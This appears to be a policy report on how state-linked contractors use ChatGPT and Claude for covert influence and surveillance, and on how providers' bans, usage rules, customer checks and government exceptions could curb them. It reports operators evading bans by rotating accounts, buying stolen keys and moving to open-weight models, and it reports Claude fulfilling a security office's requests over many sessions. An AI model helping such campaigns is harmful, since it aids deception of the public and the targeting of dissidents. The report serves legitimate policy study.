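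The surveillance cases in Anthropic's report suggest that the documents users draft can help distinguish contractors from officials. One group of Chinese users drafted bids and brochures for surveillance software, as well as messages to recruit Uyghurs in Syria. Anthropic thought, with low confidence, that they worked for a contractor, since a security service has little reason to bid for its own contracts. Another user, at a local state security bureau, wrote a manual on using AI for the bureau's daily briefings on dissidents, apparently to train colleagues.

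Several elaborate campaigns have not been linked to a contractor or a state. For example, the International Burke Institute claimed to be a group of experts based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its site and found that 34 were copied, some under the wrong author's name. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* adds that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, so OpenAI did not conclude how they were related to the users in Russia.

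The providers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones, so the table can't show what share of all influence work contractors do. OpenAI also had a stake in its June report because, as CyberScoop pointed out, it is raising money to build data centres in the United States. CyberScoop added that OpenAI did not claim foreign propaganda was behind American opposition to data centres.

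### Why two October campaigns scored 4 and 5

Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, devised it in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It measures how far a campaign's material has spread beyond its own accounts.

| Category | What it means | Campaigns in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Tariff cartoons, Kenya |
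| 2 | Several platforms without spreading beyond the campaign, or several communities on one platform | LKM, BBS, data centres, Iranian opposition |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Rybar, Burke Institute, Iranian propaganda bodies, Bangladesh, UAE |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry the material | Argentina, anti-Western articles in Africa, Central African Republic, articles under false names |
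| 5 | A prominent person spreads it or responds to it | Fake research centre in Latin America |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or a call for violence | None |

None of the five campaigns that OpenAI exposed in May 2024, including STOIC's, scored above 2. The two October campaigns scored higher because their operators got material into real news outlets. OpenAI had already given two campaigns a low 4 in February for the same reason, so only the score of 5 was new. One of the February campaigns had placed articles in African outlets under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's research archive, which any editor could also have searched.

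The Iranian campaign in October used seven false names to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Almost 100 of the articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The articles scored 4, while the social media comments that the same users generated scored 2 because hardly anyone reacted to them.

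NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, who thought AI had made these articles good enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to get its articles into such outlets a few years earlier.

AI mattered less in the campaign that scored 5. Its Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The center employed local researchers, who wrote much of its material and seem not to have known whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors, but also to write some fake leaked documents and audio scripts.

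In one of these reports, they claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, Peru, from a fake education office in May 2026. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported such an event, the Polish press picked it up, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering. The score of 5 was for that reaction.

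The press reports confirm the school event and the politician's reaction. The claim that a fake email caused the event comes from operators known to have taken credit for other people's work. A copy of the email from the school would settle whether the claim is true.

A high score does not mean that many people saw the material. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and one of the tweets written for the wider network had over 150,000 views, but OpenAI gave that campaign a 3. The African campaign scored 4, although only one of its Facebook pages had as many as 3,000 followers. A single breakthrough into the press can raise a campaign's score, so the scale is useful for spotting campaigns that have spread beyond their original audience. It can't be used to compare audiences or measure changes of opinion.

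### What a ban achieves when operators can switch

A banned customer can go to another provider. Like the operator of A2Z, the Kenyan operator seems to have tried this, since OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's platform. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Others can buy stolen account keys, and the records then point to the keys' rightful owners.

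Operators who switch to an open-weight model are much harder to track. No provider could have banned the groups in China, Iran and Israel whose AI agents the New York Times described in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic see only the operators who use their closed models, so their reports can't show how many have switched.

In October 2025, the user tied to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused, but the campaign went ahead. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports also mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models that the operators ran on their own machines. The posts that OpenAI found had very few views, and the user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's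 accounts within days.

Writing short comments doesn't take the best model available, so a ban from ChatGPT or Claude does little harm to most influence vendors. A ban may hurt them more on harder jobs, such as building software. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it. The ban would have done more good if it had come while the consultant still needed Claude to write the code.

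Some operators keep using American models when they have alternatives. The Chinese users who campaigned against American data centres wrote their posts with ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it can't tell why they chose it. Convenience may be part of the reason. As long as some operators do this, providers will keep finding campaigns that nobody else has noticed.

A ban is more effective when the provider also shares what it found. An operator that runs its own model still needs social media accounts, websites and phone numbers, which other companies can remove. In LKM's case, Anthropic published an identifier that linked about 70 apparently separate news sites to one account. Other companies can use it to look for sites that Anthropic missed, whichever model wrote the articles.

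Banning an account also means the provider can no longer observe the operator. OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead if the user had been unable to log in two weeks after the refusal. But a provider that leaves an account open to watch it continues to serve someone who may be harassing dissidents. A provider could reasonably wait a few days to map a network if its model refuses the harmful requests in the meantime. Waiting is harder to defend when the model is still fulfilling those requests, as Claude did over many sessions for one of the Chinese security offices.

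## Writing access rules for intermediaries

Model providers usually ban a vendor only after it has used the model for weeks or months. Access rules, the conditions on which a provider accepts and keeps customers, can prevent some of that work and give the provider firm grounds for a ban when prevention fails. These rules are hard to write for intermediaries because the firm that signs up is often not the one that wants the campaign.

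### Rules on conduct

Some rules forbid an act regardless of who the client is. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use fake people, accounts or news outlets to mislead the public about where a message comes from or how many people agree with it. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas. It also forbids customers to hide who sponsors content meant to influence public opinion or officials, or to seed chatbots with pages that misrepresent their origin or independence. Customers may not build tools for such campaigns or market them as a service. This last rule would cover a software company like BBS in Istanbul even if its own staff never posted anything.

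OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are less detailed but stricter in one respect. They forbid deceit, spam and impersonation in general terms, and they also forbid all political campaigning and lobbying, even when done openly. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

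| Work | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of openly signed messages for a candidate | Forbidden | Allowed if accurate |
| Lobbying for a client the agency names | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Comments from invented citizens | Forbidden as deceit | Forbidden by name |
| Seeding chatbots through sites that pose as independent | Not named, but deceptive | Forbidden by name |
| Software for running fake accounts | Not named | Forbidden by name |

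An earlier version of Anthropic's policy was as strict as OpenAI's, barring customers from promoting any candidate, party or issue and from lobbying officials. Anthropic eased those limits in 2025, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. It now counts writing campaign material as a legitimate request when it tests its models on elections. The test pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them. That is a good result for requests that look harmful, but it gives little idea of how often Claude helps with covert work. A vendor's request can look harmless, such as one for ten short comments about electricity bills.

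OpenAI's ban is easier to enforce because its staff don't have to judge whether a campaign is honest. But it shuts out small parties and charities that are willing to sign their messages, and it may miss a foreign government that wants to improve its image without supporting any candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic's approach fits the harm from influence-for-hire better, but the company then has the difficult job of spotting deception in text that seldom shows it.

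Other providers' rules are looser or harder to enforce. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy forbade deceptive impersonation, misleading claims about democratic processes and passing off AI content as a person's work, but did not mention hidden sponsors. Meta's policy for its open-weight Llama 4 models forbids disinformation and fake online engagement, but Meta can't see what people do with the models after downloading them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that puts no limits on use. Vendors can escape the strictest rules by switching models, but each provider's rules still determine what its own product helps to build.

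A rule against hidden sponsorship should apply when readers would wrongly think that nobody paid for an article, or be misled about who did. Public-relations firms can object that much lawful press work involves some discretion about clients, but the rule should not affect most of this work. A press release names the company that issued it, and a speechwriter's words appear under the speaker's name.

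The rules also need to protect dissidents, because a ban on fake personas, read literally, covers an activist in Tehran who posts under an invented name. A provider can avoid this by exempting one unpaid person who writes their own views under one pseudonym. The ban would then apply once there is a second invented person or an undisclosed payer.

### Rules on ownership

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It had already refused customers based in those countries. According to RTÉ, the company said that some groups had kept access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, and that they could use Claude to build services for hostile military and intelligence agencies. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled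 by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* called the change the first such step by a major US AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) linked it to the chief executive's public support for technology sanctions on China.

The rule would bar GoLaxy from buying Claude through a wholly owned office in another country, as Anthropic intended. But influence vendors often work from permitted countries, as LKM did from France, BBS from Turkey and STOIC from Israel. Nothing publicly known about these companies' owners suggests that the rule would have barred them.

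Knowing who owns a company also doesn't show who its clients are. If an agency in Paris uses Claude to write articles for a Russian ministry, the ministry receives the articles without using Claude itself. The agency could then argue that it hasn't broken Anthropic's rule against customers giving people in unsupported countries access to its services.

The 50 percent ownership threshold is also crude. A Chinese-owned games studio in Europe loses access although it has nothing to do with propaganda, while a company can pass even if a state institute holds a fifth of its shares and chooses its chairman. Providers can use ownership to refuse the clearest cases, but they need other checks for the rest.

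### Checking identity, owners and clients

A provider needs a contractual right to question customers before it can check them. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. The terms do not require Anthropic to request this information from every customer.

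Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register the applications they built on its models, and in early 2021 it clarified that it did not allow applications that generated tweets or Instagram posts. In November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. Reviewing each application by hand suits a company with few customers, but providers today have many more, so they have to choose which customers to question and what to ask them.

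| Check | What it can show | Who can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company exists and the applicant acts for it | A real agency with a covert sideline, such as LKM |
| Beneficial owner | Which people ultimately own or control the company | An independent firm that works for anyone who pays |
| End client | The government or party the work is for | A firm willing to lie |
| Foreign-agent register | Clients that the firm has declared | A vendor that works from abroad |

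Public records often don't identify a company's beneficial owner. The EU's highest court ended general public access to registers of owners in 2022, and in 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners. The provider usually has to ask the customer and compare the answer with payment details and the company register.

Providers have to ask about the end client, because if they ask only who pays, they may get only the name of another agency, as they would have with Havas. One workable wording is: "Will you use the service to influence the public or officials for a government, a political party or a state-owned body, directly or through another company? If so, which?" A covert vendor will answer no, but that still helps the provider, because a false answer is a breach of contract and is much easier to prove than deceptive intent in a batch of comments.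 It may also help a prosecutor later.

A provider can use a foreign-agent register to confirm what a firm says about its clients. An entry counts in the firm's favour because it shows that the firm disclosed a client. Treating it as a warning sign would punish honest firms and discourage others from registering. A missing entry means little unless the firm does work that the register covers.

Because agencies will object that client lists are confidential, the provider can ask only about governments, parties and state-owned bodies, and agree to keep the answers confidential. It can also exempt small customers. A two-person agency that writes a few hundred texts a month poses little risk, and collecting ownership papers could cost it more than its subscription does. Checks could begin when a customer wants to produce public messages in bulk or let software post them automatically.

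### What a flag is worth

Covert vendors are rare, so even a good check will mostly flag innocent firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 100,000 agencies as customers and that 50 of them do covert work for a state. A check that catches 90 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would flag 45 covert vendors and 1,999 innocent agencies.

The check flags 45 of the 50 covert vendors. It also flags 1,999 of the 99,950 honest agencies, or 2 percent. Only about 2.2 percent of the 2,044 flagged firms are covert vendors, so a provider that banned every flagged firm would ban about 44 honest agencies for each covert vendor.

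A flag should therefore start a review. If a person reviewed every flagged account, recognised 80 percent of the covert vendors and wrongly judged 1 percent of the honest firms to be covert, they would catch 36 of the 45 covert vendors and misjudge 20 of the 1,999 honest firms. Nearly two-thirds of the accounts they judged to be covert vendors would be correctly identified. At an hour per account, the review would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

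The provider could instead check only customers that produce political material for governments. Suppose there are 2,000 of these, including 40 of the 50 covert vendors.

| Invented procedure | Covert vendors found | Honest firms flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 100,000 agencies | 45 | 1,999 | 2.2% |
| Check all, then review each flag | 36 | 20 | 64% |
| Check only the 2,000 doing political work | 36 | 39 | 48% |

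Checking the smaller group finds as many covert vendors as checking everyone and reviewing the results, at a fraction of the cost, and the provider could still review those 75 flags in two weeks. But vendors can evade this by claiming to be in another business, such as selling shoes. The provider would miss all ten covert firms outside the group, and more firms would avoid the checks once the procedure became known.

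The figures also hold only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check. If both rely on the same clue, such as a customer's country, the reviewer will confirm many false flags. In this example, 20 honest firms still face a ban after review, so the provider needs an appeals process, which OpenAI offers.

### Vetted access in cyber security and biology

Providers already vet some customers. Anthropic's models block certain requests about hacking and biology, but people with a legitimate need can apply for looser safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a programme called Daybreak, which gives makers of voting machines special access to models for cyber defence if they are on the US Election Assistance Commission's public register.

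Influence work does not fit this arrangement well. A request for working malware is unusual enough for software to block, and the provider can then decide who may have it. A comment praising a president reads the same whether a supporter or a contractor asked for it, so blocking all such comments until customers proved their good faith would stop much ordinary speech. Trustworthy applicants are also harder to identify, because the persuasion trade has no credentials comparable to a biologist's university and safety committee. A well-known agency's name proves little, as Bell Pottinger's work in Iraq showed.

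A provider could adapt this arrangement by letting anyone write a speech or a leaflet but requiring verification for bulk work, such as sending automated political messages to thousands of people or publishing hundreds of articles a week for a government. Verified agencies would name their end clients and agree to label the output. In return, they could do bulk work that the provider would otherwise interrupt.

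### Binding resellers and platforms

A provider's rules do little if a vendor can buy the same model from somebody else. OpenAI's November policy requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Anthropic forbids resale without approval and applies its usage policy to customers who get access through cloud companies and authorised resellers.

Using OpenAI's models to power an application's features does not by itself bring a company under OpenAI's requirement, which leaves a gap for influence vendors. A platform like BBS's, or the service that ran more than 100 personas for several clients, would count as an application, even though a provider would want to know who its customers are. The exemption makes sense for a spelling checker, but a provider could withdraw it for applications that post or send messages to the public on their customers' behalf.

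The terms also have to reach the last buyer. Anthropic's contract for customers who buy through Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, includes the usage policy and the list of supported countries. Its 2024 terms for Google's cloud limited both customers and their users to supported countries (Anthropic, 2024). But contracts that reproduce a policy can go out of date. Thomson Reuters attached Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) to a contract, and the cloud platform Databricks published a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from November 2025, a year before the approval rule for intermediaries took effect. A contract should refer to the current policy and require the intermediary to pass on changes.

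Cloud marketplaces can also prevent the provider from seeing misuse. Amazon, for example, promises customers of its Bedrock service that it won't share their prompts with the companies that developed the models. Only the cloud company can then look for a network of fake commenters, so the provider needs it to promise that it will.

Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for everything done under their accounts and let the company suspend them, but a right to ask for information is weaker than a right to inspect records. For agencies and resellers that serve governments or parties, a stronger contract would require the intermediary to:

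1. record the end client of each such job before giving access;
2. put the same duties on its own subcontractors;
3. keep usage records separate for each client, for a year;
4. answer questions about a named account within a few days;
5. allow an independent auditor to compare its records with its invoices.

An agency may have one covert client and 50 honest ones, and separate records let the provider cut off the covert campaign without stopping the agency's other work. Many resellers fear that the provider will take their customer list and sell to those customers directly, so the independent auditor would report only breaches.

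Large agencies can absorb the cost of these duties more easily than small ones. Applying the duties only to work for governments and political parties would spare most of the industry. Some small agencies would still probably give up public-sector work, and a provider should weigh that loss against the few covert vendors it expects to catch.

### Monitoring customers and sharing findings

Monitoring catches what the entry checks miss, but it requires reading some of what customers write. A provider can limit the intrusion by having software look first for signs of a network, such as one customer writing as dozens of people, and letting staff read the text only after the software finds such a sign. A journalist or opposition group would still have reason to worry about who reads their text and where it goes next.

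Operators move between models, so one provider's findings are useful to others. Anthropic shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities and other companies "where appropriate". OpenAI says it publishes its findings to help industry, governments and civil society identify and disrupt such operations (*June 2026 Threat Report*, 2026).

Sharing customer information needs a clear basis in the contract. Anthropic's commercial terms treat customers' inputs and outputs as confidential, and allow the company to share them only with its own staff, agents and advisers or where the law requires it. A provider that intends to warn its competitors should tell customers in advance. It usually doesn't need to share customers' text, because the web addresses, account names and phone numbers behind a campaign are more useful to a social platform than the prompts, and reveal less about the customer's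 other business.

Providers should share only reviewed cases. In the screening example, if one provider passed on all 2,044 flags and the others acted on them, 1,999 honest agencies could lose access to every major closed model at once. Each warning should include the evidence and identify which step of attribution it supports. If the provider later reverses its decision, it should tell everyone who received the warning.

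Sharing with governments carries a different risk, because a list of accounts that criticise a ruling party may identify covert operatives, exiles or both, and an error could put someone in prison. Before it gives names to officials, a provider should ask whether the accounts criticise those officials' government. If they do, the provider can still remove the network and publish how it worked without identifying individuals.

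### Exceptions for governments

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an exception that expressly permits covert influence operations. Both companies allow for contracts that the public can't read, though in different ways.

Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including finding other countries' covert campaigns. Anthropic's ban on disinformation campaigns still applied to them. The current usage policy is less specific. It lets Anthropic adjust the limits in contracts with certain governments if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate, and it does not list any limits as non-negotiable.

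OpenAI requires customers to get approval for national security and intelligence uses. Its principles for this work rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgment, and uses that evade the law or official oversight. They do not mention influence operations or exclude intelligence operations as a category. OpenAI expects its decisions on individual cases to build up into a set of precedents, but promises to share these only within the company.

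Another reported limit is that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon excludes intelligence agencies' work under Title 50, the part of US law that generally governs covert action by agencies such as the CIA. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) describes a post by an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, who said the company's head of national security partnerships had told him this. But the military has its own authority, and in a law passed in 2019 Congress affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct clandestine operations in the information environment. The fake accounts that attacked China's vaccine belonged to the military, so the exclusion would probably not cover a similar campaign.

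The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether an AI provider can hold a government to any limits, though it concerned uses other than influence operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the chronology from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove it within 180 days.

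OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* claims that the contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* argues that the company treats compliance with the law as a sufficient safeguard. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public has to take the limits on trust.

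Courts have so far disagreed about Hegseth's response. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, called the measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but not to punish the company more widely, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse expected it to agree, based on its record in similar cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

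A provider can therefore still refuse a government's terms, but doing so may be expensive. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other providers now have a reason not to raise influence work when they negotiate. Secret military propaganda aimed at foreigners can be lawful under US law, so a contract allowing "any lawful use" would permit another campaign like the vaccine one unless a separate clause forbade it. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic kept its ban on disinformation campaigns when it loosened its national security terms.

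OpenAI argues that elected institutions, rather than a few private companies, should decide how a democracy uses AI. This is the best case for deferring to governments, and it is persuasive where voters can find out what was done. But officials concealed the vaccine campaign from the public for four years and overrode objections from their own diplomats, so the usual democratic checks had little chance to work. If a provider declines to help with such a campaign, the government can still run it by other means.

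A government may legitimately deceive an enemy commander, as the Pentagon's planned decoy phones would do. AI providers could publish an exception that allows deception of armed forces but still forbids invented citizens or news outlets aimed at civilians. They could do so without revealing anything about a classified contract. Applying the same rule to every government would also answer the complaint that providers' rules restrain only their own country's rivals.

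### Four customers

The rules are easier to judge when applied to specific applicants. The four applicants here are invented, but each resembles a firm that investigators have described.

If an American agency applies for access and says it works for a foreign government, and its FARA entry confirms this, the provider knows who the applicant and client are and can turn to the work itself. Labelled videos and articles raise no problem under Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI would have to decide whether they count as lobbying. A set of websites with separate names, each disclosing the sponsor at the foot of the page, is a borderline case because the names suggest independent publishers. The provider could accept the job on condition that the notice appears at the top of each page and in any file written for AI systems. It should refuse a site that denies having outside funding, as the Hanover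 Institute's did at first. If the agency also wants a chatbot to text voters as "Emma", Anthropic's policy requires the agency to tell them at the start that they are talking to an AI.

The second applicant is a new firm in a permitted country, with no entry in the company register and no named directors. It could be another BlackCore or a group of exiles hiding from a secret police force. The provider can offer a small account immediately and withhold bulk access until it learns, in confidence, who owns the firm and whom it works for. Exiles who can't safely send documents could ask a known human rights organisation to vouch for them. A firm that refuses every option does not get bulk access. The provider doesn't have to accuse the firm of anything and should not report the refusal to other companies as evidence of a covert operation.

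The third case is a research company that began inside a state institute. If it were in China, Anthropic's regional rule would settle the matter. Suppose it is in a permitted country, and the institute owns only 20 percent of the shares but supplies the servers, half the staff and the chairman. The institute's stake is too small to fail a 50 percent ownership test, so the provider has to look at control, and should treat the company and the institute as one customer. The use also matters. Translating scientific papers is harmless, but if the company wants to build software that finds critical posts for officials to delete, Anthropic's ban on identifying content for a government to censor applies, even though the software posts nothing itself.

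The last applicant is a defence contractor that works for the provider's own government and holds a secret contract for influence services. The provider can verify its identity and ownership and knows who its client is. OpenAI would have to approve the use, and Anthropic would have to decide whether to adjust its limits by contract. Either could supply tools for detecting foreign campaigns, translation, and writing messages that the military signs. Neither should help the contractor create fake local people to address a foreign public, since both would refuse that work to a Turkish or Emirati firm. Even if the contractor says that the law allows the work and the details are classified, the provider can ask for a written statement of who the audience is and whose name the messages will carry. The statement need not reveal a target or a date. If the contractor can't give one, the provider should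 decline that part of the work, even if that means losing the rest of the contract.
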